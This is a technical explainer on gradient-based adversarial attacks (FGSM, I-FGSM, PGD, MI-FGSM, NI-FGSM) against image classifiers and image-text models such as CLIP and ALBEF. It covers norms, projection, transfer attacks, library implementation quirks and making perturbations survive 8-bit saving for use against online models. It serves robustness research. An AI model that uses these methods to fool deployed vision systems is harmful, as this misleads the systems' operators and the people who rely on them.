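# Momentum-normalised gradient steps and epsilon-bounded projection in adversarial attacks on image-text models

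## Adversarial perturbations and the models they are tested on

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a model's input that causes the model to get it wrong. The input may be a photograph, a sentence, or both. People often can't see the change, or see it only as faint noise. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, printed pictures with and without such changes and pointed a phone at the prints. The phone's image classifier recognised the clean print of a washing machine as a washer and got the altered prints wrong.

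Most methods for finding perturbations use the gradient, which gives, for each value in the input, how fast the model's error would rise if that value increased slightly. The attacker moves the input a small step in a direction based on the gradient, brings it back within a set limit if it is too far from the original, and repeats. MI-FGSM, a widely used refinement, chooses the direction from a running sum of rescaled gradients instead of the latest gradient alone.

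Random noise does far less damage than a computed perturbation, even when the noise is much larger. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains this using a linear model, which multiplies each of its n input values by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose every value changes by a tiny amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. If the weights have average magnitude m, the total rises by εmn. An image has many values, so n is large and even a very small ε can change the total substantially. Random noise raises some terms and lowers others, and on average these changes cancel. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and his co-authors conjectured that they are close enough to linear for the same method to work, and the attack they based on this conjecture worked well.

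### The attack as an optimisation problem

Write x for the original input, δ for the perturbation, y for the correct answer and J for the loss, the number that training tries to make small. For a classifier J is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class. A model that gives the correct class 90% has a loss of about 0.1; at 1% the loss is about 4.6. An untargeted attack looks for the perturbation that makes this number as large as possible while staying within a bound ε:

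$$\max_{\delta}\; J(x+\delta,\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \epsilon$$

In a targeted attack the attacker picks a wrong answer y* in advance and makes the loss for that answer small:

$$\min_{\delta}\; J(x+\delta,\, y^{*}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \epsilon$$

A targeted attack is a stricter test than an untargeted one. Kurakin and colleagues pointed out that on ImageNet, a photo collection with many closely related categories, an untargeted attack may only make the model mistake one breed of sled dog for another. They therefore also targeted the class to which the model assigned the lowest probability, which produces mistakes like labelling a dog as an aeroplane.

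Neither problem requires misclassification. A high loss usually accompanies a wrong answer but doesn't guarantee one, so an attack can finish without changing the model's answer. Papers therefore report success as a rate.

*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) defines a separate perturbation and bound for each input when a model takes several. For text, the bound is normally the number of words that may be replaced, very often one.

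### Norms and the pixel convention

The double bars in the constraint stand for a norm, which measures the size of δ. That size depends on which norm is used. A perturbation that changes only three values, by 2, −1 and 2, has size 5 under the L1 norm, 3 under the L2 norm and 2 under the L∞ norm.

- The L1 norm adds up the absolute values: 2 + 1 + 2 = 5.
- The L2 norm is the ordinary length: the square root of 4 + 1 + 4, which is 3.
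- The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute value: 2.

With ε = 2, this perturbation satisfies an L-infinity bound but violates the other two. The set of all inputs within ε of the original is called the epsilon ball, though under the L-infinity norm it is a box, since each value can move up or down by up to ε independently of the others.

Most attacks on images limit the L-infinity norm of the perturbation, which is the largest change to any single colour value. Goodfellow and colleagues justified this limit by how digital images are stored. Images often use 8 bits per colour value, which gives 256 levels and discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the range. They argued that a classifier should give the same answer if every change is smaller than that step. The L-infinity norm also does not grow with the number of pixels, although the perturbation's effect on the model can.

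Researchers usually rescale pixel levels from the range 0 to 255 to the range 0 to 1, so they write the bound as a fraction of 255. A bound of 8/255 (about 0.031) lets each red, green or blue value move by at most 8 levels. A value of 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108, while a value of 3 can fall no further than 0 because the result must still be a valid image. The limit on each value is tight, but a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the attacker may change every one of them by the full amount.

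The pixel scale used for ε varies between papers, so it needs checking. Kurakin and colleagues left pixels on the 0–255 scale, so their ε of 16 is what others write as 16/255. For image-text models, *On Success and Simplicity* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used 2/255 as its main setting, while *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used 8/255, a bound four times as large.

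### FGSM, I-FGSM and PGD

The oldest of the standard gradient attacks takes a single step. Goodfellow and colleagues called it the fast gradient sign method, FGSM:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x J(x,y)\right)$$

Here ∇ₓJ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and the sign function reduces each entry to +1 or −1 (or 0 where the gradient is zero). Every value with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly ε, taking the input to a corner of the box. If the loss were linear, this would be the best possible move, and it requires only one gradient computation. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, FGSM with ε = 0.25 gave a simple softmax classifier an error rate of 99.9%. That ε is large, a quarter of the full range, but it was justified on the grounds that MNIST images are essentially ink or no ink, and people can still read the altered digits.

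The loss is not linear over larger distances, so one long step can go astray. Kurakin and colleagues took many short ones of size α and recomputed the gradient each time:

$$x_{0} = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\!\left\{x_t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x J(x_t,y)\right)\right\}$$

Clip moves any image value more than ε from the original back to the ε limit, and any value below 0 or above 255 back into the valid range. This procedure was originally named the basic iterative method but is now better known as I-FGSM. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao et al., 2017) uses the name I-FGSM and adds momentum to the method to produce MI-FGSM. For a targeted attack, y* replaces y and the plus sign in front of α becomes a minus.

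Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, recognised the same loop as an instance of projected gradient descent, PGD, a standard method for optimisation under constraints:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\!\left(x_t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x J(x_t,y)\right)\right)$$

S is the set of perturbations the attacker may use, and Π replaces a point outside x + S with the nearest point inside. When S is the L-infinity box, Π is the same as clipping to within ε of x, so the PGD and I-FGSM formulas are nearly identical. In practice they differ in that I-FGSM starts at the original image, while PGD usually starts at a random point in x + S, which lets a researcher run it several times from different points. FGSM can be seen as a one-step attempt at the same maximisation. Papers use the name "PGD" loosely, with or without a random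 start.

### White-box and transfer attacks

All these formulas use the gradient, and computing it requires the model's parameters. An attack is called white-box when the attacker has those parameters, as anyone who downloads an open-source model does.

An attacker without the victim model's parameters can attempt a transfer attack, which means computing the perturbation on a different model, the surrogate, and hoping that it also works on the victim. The term "black-box" is broader and also covers attacks that send the victim many queries and learn from its replies. Yu and colleagues ruled out queries. Their attacker cannot see the victim's architecture, parameters, gradients or outputs, and works from a surrogate and some harmless image-text pairs.

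According to Dong and colleagues, perturbations transfer because different models learn similar boundaries between classes around a given image. To a first approximation, a step computed on the surrogate helps against the victim when the two models' gradients point in roughly compatible directions, so that the step also raises the victim's loss. Often the gradients are only weakly aligned. Dong and colleagues computed perturbations on the image classifier Inception v3 and tested them on Inception v4. I-FGSM fooled Inception v3 on every image but Inception v4 on only 22.8%, while FGSM, a cruder method, fooled Inception v3 on 72.3% and Inception v4 on 28.2%. A stronger white-box attack can thus be a weaker transfer attack, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which of the two settings it was measured in.

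### Models that take images and text

Vision-language models combine images and text at different stages, which affects what an attacker can target. CLIP has separate encoders for images and text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a vector of numbers, and the model compares the two by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. ALBEF and TCL also start with separate encoders, but then pass both embeddings through a fusion module that produces one joint embedding. In a third design, used by LLaVA, an image encoder feeds a large language model, which generates the output text. Jain and colleagues note that the encoders in such systems have often been pretrained on a single kind of data and retain weaknesses from that training, so a perturbation that fools the encoder also gives every later component misleading features.

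CLIP has no class label to put into J. The usual substitute is the mismatch between the image and its own caption t:

$$J(x+\delta,\,t) = -\cos\!\left(f_I(x+\delta),\; f_T(t)\right)$$

f_I and f_T are the image and text encoders. Raising this loss drives the picture's embedding away from the caption's, and the gradient step and the bound carry over unchanged. For models with a fusion module, Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, instead pushed the joint embedding away from where it was before the attack.

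### What counts as success

An attack on a classifier succeeds if the model outputs a wrong label or, in a targeted attack, the label the attacker chose. In image-text retrieval, the model ranks a pool of captions for a given picture (text retrieval) or a pool of pictures for a given caption (image retrieval). CLIP ranks by similarity alone. ALBEF and TCL use similarity to choose a shortlist, then order it by a score from the fusion module.

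Yu and colleagues count a success when the correct match ranked first before the attack and no longer does afterwards, leaving out items the model already got wrong. Ren and colleagues also report a stricter measure, in which the correct match must fall out of the top ten. The two measures are labelled R@1 and R@10, which is confusing because R@1 usually means the share of queries a retrieval model gets right, while in most attack tables it means the share the attack spoils. The attack Ren and colleagues propose, computed on ALBEF and tested in text retrieval on a CLIP model, scores 52.52% at R@1 and 17.58% at R@10. In many of the R@1 successes, the correct caption has presumably slipped only a few places.

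In the same authors' results, plain PGD, which changes only the image, succeeds far less often when transferred to another model than in the white-box setting. The results are R@1 success rates for text retrieval on 1,000 Flickr30k images, with a bound of 2/255. One of the two CLIP models uses a vision transformer (ViT) as its image encoder, and the other uses a convolutional network (CNN).

| Surrogate | Tested on ALBEF | Tested on TCL | Tested on CLIP (ViT) | Tested on CLIP (CNN) |
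|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 57.04% | 3.69% | 8.34% | 9.96% |
| TCL | 7.82% | 81.98% | 7.24% | 10.34% |
| CLIP (ViT) | 1.98% | 3.90% | 69.57% | 5.75% |
| CLIP (CNN) | 1.98% | 3.79% | 0.74% | 84.16% |

The white-box results lie on the diagonal. Perturbations from ALBEF do worse on TCL than on either CLIP model, so sharing a design does not obviously help here. Yu and colleagues used a wider bound and got the opposite result, with 24.47% on TCL and 10.95% on CLIP with the vision transformer. The bound may explain the difference, but the papers also differ in other settings.

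In *Pay Less Attention to Function Words for Free Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2025), a targeted retrieval attack succeeds when the item the attacker chose ranks first, or in the top five.

An image can be captioned correctly in many ways, so researchers score the model's captions against human-written ones and report how far the score falls. When Yu and colleagues reused images perturbed for retrieval to attack captioning, the score on CIDEr, a common measure of agreement with human captions, fell from 133.3 to 56.3. This is a large loss of quality, but it can't be converted into a percentage of images fooled. However, *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026), which studies universal perturbations that apply the same δ to every image, cautions that those that damage retrieval may fail on captioning. Captioning depends on finer visual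 detail than retrieval, which relies on the overall similarity of picture and text.

Definitions of a successful attack are loosest for visual question answering. *Survey of Adversarial Robustness in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines an attack on any model that answers in text as one that changes the model's output from what it gives on the clean input. Read literally, that counts harmless rewordings and wrong answers that the attack happened to correct as successes. The drop in accuracy is a safer measure. Jiang and colleagues summarise an evaluation by Cui and colleagues in which perturbed images greatly reduced performance on classification and captioning but only slightly reduced it on question answering. Perhaps a model can still answer a question about one detail when the perturbation prevents it from describing the whole scene correctly.

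## One iteration: normalise, accumulate, step and project

MI-FGSM is I-FGSM with a running sum of gradients in place of the latest one. Dong and colleagues start at the original image, x₀ = x, with the sum at zero, m₀ = 0. An iteration begins with the gradient at the current image:

$$G_t = \nabla_x J(x_t, y)$$

The attack normalises this gradient, dividing it by its L1 norm, and adds it to the sum:

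$$m_{t+1} = \mu\, m_t + \frac{G_t}{\|G_t\|_1}$$

It then moves every pixel value by α, up or down according to the sign of the matching entry in the sum, and clips the result to the epsilon ball and to valid pixel values:

$$x_{t+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\!\left\{x_t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(m_{t+1})\right\}$$

The decay factor μ sets how much of the old sum carries over. When μ = 0, nothing carries over and the method reduces to I-FGSM. When μ = 1, the sum is the plain total of all normalised gradients so far. Dong and colleagues used this setting in their main experiments. For values in between, a gradient from k iterations ago has weight μᵏ, so with μ = 0.9 a gradient from ten iterations ago keeps about 35% of its original weight.

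For a targeted attack, Dong and colleagues subtract the step, as in I-FGSM. Torchattacks, an open-source attack library for PyTorch, negates the loss and still adds the step. The two are equivalent because negating the loss also negates the normalised gradient, the accumulated sum and the sign of that sum.

### Why normalise at all

Without momentum, normalising the gradient doesn't change the step. Dividing by a positive number can't change a sign, and I-FGSM uses only the gradient's sign, so it takes the same step whether the gradient is (6, −3, 1) or a thousandth of that. With momentum, the step uses the sign of a sum of gradients, so their relative sizes matter. If one gradient is a hundred times larger than the next, the smaller one has hardly any influence on the sign of the sum. Dong and colleagues normalise because they noticed that gradients vary in magnitude from one iteration to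 the next.

Cross-entropy gives one reason to expect this. Let p be the probability that a classifier gives to the correct class, and take the gradient of the loss with respect to the class scores, the numbers that the model converts into probabilities. The gradient's entry for the correct class is p − 1, and its entry for every other class is that class's probability. Those probabilities add up to 1 − p, so the L1 norm is 2(1 − p). The norm is 0.02 when the model is 99% sure of the right answer, and 1.98, about a hundred times as large, when the attack has pushed that probability down to 1%. The gradient at the pixels also depends on the layers in between, so it won't follow this formula exactly. But in an untargeted attack that works, raw gradients will tend to grow, and a raw sum would consist mostly of the latest ones. In a targeted attack, p is the probability of the chosen wrong answer,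 which starts low and rises, so the raw gradients tend to shrink and the early ones would dominate the sum.

Scaling every gradient by the same positive constant doesn't change the sign of m, because it scales the whole sum. For example, storing pixels from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 255 makes every gradient 255 times larger, and averaging the loss over a batch of 32 images makes each image's gradient 32 times smaller. Only differences in scale between iterations matter, so each image in a batch needs its own norm, as in Torchattacks.

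### A worked example

In this example, an "image" has three values, none near black or white, and the attack runs for two iterations with μ = 1, α = 4/255 and ε = 8/255. The first gradient is (6, −3, 1), with an L1 norm of 10. The second is (−0.01, −0.06, −0.03), with an L1 norm of 0.1, which is a hundred times smaller.

| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gradient, normalised | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
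| Second gradient, normalised | −0.1 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Sum of the normalised gradients | 0.5 | −0.9 | −0.2 |
| Sum of the raw gradients | 5.99 | −3.06 | 0.97 |

The first step is the same for every method, because a single gradient has the same signs with or without normalisation. It moves the three values by +4, −4 and +4 levels, where a level is 1/255. The second step depends on what the attack takes the sign of:

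| Direction of the second step | Signs | Final perturbation, in levels |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised sum (MI-FGSM) | (+, −, −) | (8, −8, 0) |
| Raw sum | (+, −, +) | (8, −8, 8) |
| Second gradient alone (I-FGSM) | (−, −, −) | (0, −8, 0) |

With the raw sum, the second step is identical to the first, so the second gradient has no effect. I-FGSM reverses the first step on the first value, although the evidence for reversing is weak there because that value accounts for 60% of the first gradient and 10% of the second. MI-FGSM continues in the same direction on the first value and reverses on the third, which accounts for a larger share of the second gradient than of the first.

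These numbers are useful for testing attack code, since each mistake produces a different answer. In *Attack > Evasion > Momentum Iterative Method*, eliegoudout (2024), a user of the ART attack library, reported problems with the library's momentum code, concluded that the attack was actually I-FGSM, and suggested adding a test with a different decay value. If an attack returns the same image at μ = 0 and μ = 1 on inputs where the gradient changes direction, its momentum probably isn't working.

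### Why the L1 norm, and whether it has to be

The L1 norm has a natural connection to an L-infinity bound. If the loss is roughly linear near the current image, the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues applies, with the gradient's entries in place of the model's weights. Each value then adds at most ε|Gᵢ| to the loss, so the largest possible gain is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} G\cdot\delta \;=\; \epsilon\,\|G\|_1, \qquad \text{attained at } \delta = \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(G)$$

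MIT's *lecture 11* derives the same formula for a linear regression model. L1 is the dual norm of L-infinity, so the largest possible gain for the gradient (6, −3, 1) is 10ε.

Changing the bound changes the dual norm that determines the gain. Under an L2 bound, the best perturbation points along the gradient and gains ε times the gradient's L2 norm, here about 6.8ε. Under an L1 bound, it puts the whole change into the entry with the largest gradient magnitude, for a gain of 6ε. *Source code for advertrain.dependencies.cleverhans.utils*, from the French research institute IRT SystemX, includes a function that returns the best linear step for all three bounds. Under L1, the function splits the change equally between entries that tie for largest.

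After division by its L1 norm, each gradient thus has a best possible gain of exactly 1 per unit of ε. By the same formula, the I-FGSM step gains 0.10α against the second gradient in the example, the most that any step of that size can. The MI-FGSM step gains 0.08α and the raw-sum step only 0.02α. To a first approximation, a momentum step never gains more on the surrogate than the plain sign step would at that iteration. Any advantage of momentum has to come from later iterations or from how the result transfers to other models.

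Dong and colleagues don't rely on duality, though. They write that any distance measure would be feasible, and the reason they give for normalising, that the gradients vary in scale, applies equally to every norm. Their L2 attack keeps the L1 norm in the accumulation step, although duality would imply L2. MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.iterative_gradient_method* (2019), written at Huawei, lets the user choose the norm for its momentum attack and defaults to L-infinity.

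The choice of norm can still change individual signs. It makes no difference in the worked example, because the second gradient has the same absolute values as the first, divided by 100 and reordered, so every norm gives the same ratio between the two. But if the gradients are (4, 3, 0, 0) and (−1, −1, −1, −1), the second entry of their normalised sum is 3/7 − 1/4 with L1, which is positive, and 3/4 − 1 with L-infinity, which is negative. Relative to L-infinity, the L1 norm gives less weight to gradients spread over many pixels and more to those concentrated on a few. This seems unlikely to matter much if an attack's gradients are about equally spread out from one iteration to the next, but implementations called MI-FGSM do differ in this way.

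### When the scale of the sum matters

The MI-FGSM code in Torchattacks divides the gradient by its mean absolute value, although the documentation cites the paper by Dong and colleagues, which divides by the L1 norm. The mean is the L1 norm divided by the number of entries, N, so each term in the sum, and therefore m, is N times as large as in the published formula. The sign of m stays the same, so the attack does too. *attack.py*, an older research script for attacking Inception v3, also uses the mean. ARES, another attack library, uses the L1 norm.

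The difference is large when a method uses m without taking its sign. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, N is 150,528. L1 normalisation makes the absolute values of the gradient's entries add up to 1, so their average is 1/150,528, or about 0.0000066. Dividing by the mean absolute value instead makes that average 1.

NI-FGSM, a variant based on Nesterov's version of momentum, is the standard case. It computes the gradient at a look-ahead point, slightly further along the accumulated direction, instead of at the current image:

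$$x_t^{\text{ahead}} = x_t + \alpha\,\mu\, m_t$$

There is no sign function here, so the size of m decides how far ahead the method looks. With μ = 1 and α = 2/255, the average shift after the first iteration depends entirely on the normalisation:

| | Average entry of m | Average look-ahead shift |
|---|---|---|
| Division by the L1 norm | 1/150,528 | 0.000013 levels |
| Division by the mean absolute value | 1 | 2 levels |

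In the L1 version, the look-ahead shifts pixel values by about 0.00000005 on the 0–1 scale. Computers usually store these values as 32-bit floating-point numbers, which are spaced about 0.00000006 apart between 0.5 and 1. Rounding therefore removes the look-ahead for many pixels, making the method effectively the same as MI-FGSM.

Torchattacks divides by the mean in its NI-FGSM code, so its look-ahead is large. By the tenth iteration m contains nine gradients, and if they all agree the average shift is 18 levels, more than twice the default bound of 8. The code doesn't clip the look-ahead point, so it may compute a gradient outside the epsilon ball or at pixel values outside the valid range. It does clip the image it returns, so that image stays within the bound. Torchattacks uses the same look-ahead formula in SI-NI-FGSM, a variant that also uses scaled copies of the image.

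ARES uses the same look-ahead formula with a true L1 norm. Its SI-NI-FGSM attack uses only one copy of the image by default, which makes it plain NI-FGSM. The two libraries' versions of NI-FGSM should therefore match, but their look-ahead distances differ by a factor of N.

The NI-FGSM equations in *Adapting Step-size* (Tao, Bao and colleagues, 2023) have the same problem as ARES. They use L1-normalised gradients with no sign in the look-ahead (they also omit μ, which makes no difference at μ = 1). Anyone who implements them literally will find that Nesterov's idea adds almost nothing, and could wrongly blame the idea. When comparing NI-FGSM results, it is worth checking the line of code that normalises the gradient.

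If the gradient is zero everywhere, the division becomes 0/0, which produces an invalid number that stays in the sum for the rest of the attack. ARES prevents this in its MI-FGSM code by adding 10⁻¹⁶ to the norm, but the Torchattacks code has no such safeguard.

### Projection

Projection onto the L-infinity ball is clipping, because the bound limits each pixel value separately. Projection finds the point in the ball with the smallest L2 distance from the starting point. The square of that distance is a sum with one term per pixel value, so clipping each value minimises every term.

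The limits on valid pixel values fit in the same way, since they too restrict each value separately. Tao and colleagues write both limits in one formula, here for pixels on the 0–255 scale, where x′ is the image after the step:

$$\operatorname{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}(x')_i = \min\{255,\; x_i+\epsilon,\; \max\{0,\; x_i-\epsilon,\; x'_i\}\}$$

As they point out, this is exactly the projection onto the part of the epsilon ball that contains valid images. Torchattacks gets the same result by clipping twice, first to the ball and then to the range from 0 to 1. The order of the clips would matter only if the two intervals didn't overlap, but both always contain the original pixel value.

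Suppose the worked example continues for a third iteration with the signs still at (+, −, −). The step takes the perturbation from (8, −8, 0) to (12, −12, −4) levels, and clipping reduces it to (8, −8, −4). If the second pixel value had started at level 3, its perturbation could not have gone below −3, because pixel values cannot fall below 0, and the result would be (8, −3, −4).

For an L2 ball the coordinates share one budget, so the attack has to shrink the perturbation as a whole. If its length is greater than ε, the nearest point in the ball lies in the same direction at length ε:

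$$\Pi(\delta) = \delta\cdot\min\!\left(1,\; \frac{\epsilon}{\|\delta\|_2}\right)$$

No other point in the ball is closer to δ than the rescaled point. For any z in the ball, the distance from δ to z is at least the length of δ minus the length of z, by the triangle inequality. Since z has length at most ε, that distance is at least the length of δ minus ε, which is exactly the distance from δ to the rescaled point.

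In the L2 case, ARES rescales the perturbation and then clips pixel values to the range from 0 to 1. The result satisfies both the L2 bound and the pixel limits, because the original image is valid and clipping can only bring a value closer to the original. But it may not be the valid point nearest to the proposed image. Suppose two pixel values are 255 and 100 on the 0–255 scale, the L2 bound is 5 levels, and the proposed perturbation is (6, 8), with length 10. Rescaling gives (3, 4). The first value is already at its maximum, so clipping leaves (0, 4), with a fifth of the L2 bound unused. The true projection is (0, 5).

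Rescaling isn't a true projection for an L1 ball either, though ARES and IRT SystemX both use it there. With ε = 2, rescaling moves (3, 1) to (1.5, 0.5), which is about 1.58 away, but (2, 0) is also in the ball and only about 1.41 away. The MindSpore code contains a function for the exact L1 projection, which subtracts the same amount from every absolute value and sets any negative results to zero.

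α, ε and the pixels must share one scale. *attack.py* stores pixels from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as the usual 0 to 1, so it doubles α and ε. A bound of 16 levels becomes 32/255, and a step of one level becomes 2/255. MindSpore's momentum attack multiplies ε by the pixel range but leaves the step unscaled. This is harmless with the default range of 0 to 1. If a user sets the range to 0–255 and keeps the other defaults, the bound grows to 76.5 levels while each step remains a tenth of a level. After the default five iterations, no pixel has moved by more than half a level.

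### When clipping has any effect

To stay within the bound, Dong and colleagues suggest either clipping or setting the step size α to ε/T, where T is the number of iterations. Their printed algorithm uses the second method and has no clipping step. T steps of this size can change a pixel value by at most ε, so clipping to the epsilon ball would have no effect. Images with very dark or very bright areas still need clipping to valid pixel values.

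With this step size, a pixel value reaches the bound only if all T steps go the same way. If ε is 16 levels and there are ten iterations, each step is 1.6 levels, and a value that goes up seven times and down three times ends 6.4 levels from where it began. The attack therefore leaves much of the allowed change unused wherever the signs disagree.

Many implementations take larger steps and rely on the clip to stay within the bound. MI-FGSM in Torchattacks defaults to ten steps of 2 levels with a bound of 8, enough to cover the distance to the bound two and a half times. ARES takes twenty steps of 1 level with a bound of 4. When αT exceeds ε, a pixel value can reach the bound early and still move back in later steps.

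Clipping makes the order of the steps matter. With a bound of 8 and steps of 2, a value that starts at 0 and takes five steps up reaches 8 on the fourth, is clipped back to 8 on the fifth, and ends at 2 after three steps down. If the three downward steps come first, the value falls to −6 and then climbs to 4 without being clipped. The choice between small and large steps depends on the loss, the bound and the number of iterations the attacker can run.

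### Momentum at the bound

Clipping changes the image but not the running sum, m. While a pixel value is at the bound, m can keep growing outward, and later gradients must cancel all of it before the value moves back.

Take a value whose normalised gradient is +0.2 for five iterations and −0.2 from then on, with μ = 1 and the Torchattacks defaults of α = 2 and ε = 8 levels. (Entries in a real image are far smaller than 0.2, but only their ratio matters here.)

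| Iteration | Normalised gradient | m | Perturbation with momentum | Perturbation without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +0.2 | 0.8 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | +0.2 | 1.0 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 8 | 6 |
| 7 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 8 | 4 |
| 8 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 8 | 2 |
| 9 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 8 | 0 |
| 10 | −0.2 | 0 | 8 | −2 |
| 11 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 6 | −4 |

After five positive gradients, it takes six negative ones to make the sum negative, because the fifth only brings it to zero. (On a computer, rounding may leave a tiny remainder instead of zero, which the sign function turns into a full step.) A ten-iteration attack therefore ends with the perturbation still at +8, while I-FGSM, given the same gradients, ends at −2.

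A smaller decay factor shortens the delay. Four negative gradients are enough at μ = 0.9, and one is enough at μ = 0.5 or below, because the part of the old sum that carries over is then always smaller than one new gradient of the same size. Larger gradients can also reverse a value sooner. Normalisation fixes each iteration's total gradient at 1, so the delay depends on how much of that total falls on the pixel.

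Polyak's heavy-ball method, the classical form of momentum on which MI-FGSM draws, behaves differently at a bound. Tao and colleagues write it for this problem as

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\!\left(x_t + \alpha_t\, G_t + \mu\,(x_t - x_{t-1})\right)$$

The momentum term here is the image's last movement after projection. A value that has stayed at the bound for two iterations has not moved, so its momentum is zero and the first inward gradient moves it back inside. In MI-FGSM, the sum also includes gradients whose steps the clip cancelled. Without constraints, heavy-ball momentum can also be written as a running sum of gradients, which is why the two methods' formulas look so similar.

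The sign function is another difference. Tao and colleagues show for I-FGSM that a sign step is equivalent to a gradient step in which each coordinate has its own step size, α divided by the absolute value of its gradient entry. Unlike ordinary gradient steps, sign steps don't get shorter as the gradient shrinks near a maximum, so with a fixed α the attack can jump back and forth over a peak without settling on it.

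For these reasons, the convergence proofs for heavy-ball momentum don't carry over. In *On the Convergence of an Adaptive Momentum Method for Adversarial Attacks*, Long, Tao and colleagues (2024) trace the problem to the interaction of clipping, the sign function, the momentum and step-size settings, and gradient normalisation, and say that no convergence analysis of MI-FGSM existed. They also cite work in which sign-based methods miss the optimum even on some convex problems, the easiest kind. Both groups propose replacing the sign with step sizes that adapt to past gradients. Without a proof, the case for MI-FGSM rests on experiments, though this matters less than it would elsewhere in optimisation because an attacker needs only a wrong answer, not the exact maximum.

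### The L2 version, MI-FGM

To attack under an L2 bound, Dong and colleagues keep the running sum as it is and replace the sign step. The method is MI-FGM, without the S for "sign":

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha\,\frac{m_{t+1}}{\|m_{t+1}\|_2}$$

Each step has length α, whatever the size of m, so it doesn't matter here whether the code normalised the gradients by their L1 norm or their mean. With α = ε/T, the length of the total perturbation can't exceed ε, again by the triangle inequality. An attacker who prefers larger steps can rescale the perturbation after each one.

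MI-FGM moves each value in proportion to its entry in the sum, whereas the sign step moves every value by the same amount. With the two gradients from the worked example and α = ε/2, MI-FGM ends at about (0.68, −0.65, −0.02) times ε. The third value, where the gradients were small and disagreed, barely changes. The length of this perturbation is 94% of the allowed radius. Without momentum, the same attack ends at about (0.37, −0.66, −0.15) times ε, and the length is 77% of the radius because the two steps point in less similar directions.

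An L2 bound must be much larger than an L-infinity bound to allow the same perturbations. If all N values change by 16 levels, the L2 length of the perturbation is 16√N, and Dong and colleagues set their L2 bound to exactly that. For a 224 by 224 colour image, this is about 6,208 levels. Every perturbation with no entry above 16 satisfies this bound, but so do many others, including one that switches 592 values from black to white and leaves the other 149,936 unchanged. Success rates under the two bounds are therefore not comparable, even though both bounds are based on 16 levels.

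### Saving the image in 8 bits

The attack works with fractional pixel values. Saving the result as an ordinary 8-bit image rounds them to whole levels, so a model that later loads the file receives a slightly different perturbation.

Whole-level steps avoid most of the problem. If the original came from an 8-bit file and both α and ε are whole numbers of levels, every value of the perturbed image is a whole level too, as in the worked example. *attack.py* works this way, moving pixels one level at a time, then converting the result back to the 0–255 scale and saving it as a lossless PNG file.

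The rule α = ε/T usually gives fractional steps. With ε = 16 and ten iterations, the step is 1.6 levels. If every step moves the value, the number of upward steps minus the number of downward steps is even, so the perturbation can only end at 0, ±3.2, ±6.4, ±9.6, ±12.8 or ±16. Rounding shifts these by at most 0.4, which is small by comparison. Rounding matters more under tighter bounds. At 2/255, the main setting Ren and colleagues use for image-text models, each of ten equal steps would be 0.2 levels. A value could then end at 0, ±0.4, ±0.8, ±1.2, ±1.6 or ±2. Rounding turns these into 0, 0, ±1, ±1, ±2 and ±2, which removes the changes of 0.4 and increases those of 0.8 by a quarter.

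Some programs cut off the fraction instead of rounding to the nearest level, which is worse. A pixel at 100 with a perturbation of +0.4 goes back to 100, but with −0.4 it drops to 99, so upward changes shrink and downward ones grow. This can also alter whole-level perturbations, since a value that should be 108 may be stored as 107.99999 and come out as 107. Rounding explicitly before converting to integers fixes this.

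Rounding to the nearest level can break the bound only if the bound or an original pixel value is not a whole number of levels. For example, a bound of 0.03 on the 0–1 scale is 7.65 levels, so a perturbation at that limit rounds to 8. The attacker can prevent this by lowering the bound to 7 levels beforehand, or by clipping again after rounding to allow only whole levels within the bound.

A success rate measured on the unrounded values may therefore differ from one measured on the saved files, especially when the bound is only one or two pixel levels. An attacker sends an online model the saved file, so the relevant test is to save the image, reload it and run the model on the result.

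## Why accumulated gradients transfer better

Since momentum gives no immediate advantage on the surrogate, the case for it rests mainly on how well its perturbations work on other models. Dong and colleagues tested this on 1,000 ImageNet images that all seven of their models classified correctly. They set the bound to 16/255 and μ to 1, and gave each iterative attack ten steps. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, the success rates were:

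| Attack | Inception v3 (surrogate) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% |
| I-FGSM | 100% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% |
| MI-FGSM | 100% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

Both iterative attacks fooled the surrogate every time, but momentum more than doubled the success rate on the other three models. These classifiers are old, so the percentages are mostly of historical interest. Momentum also roughly doubled the success rates on three further models that had been adversarially trained, meaning that perturbed images were added to their training data, but the highest rate was only 15.2%.

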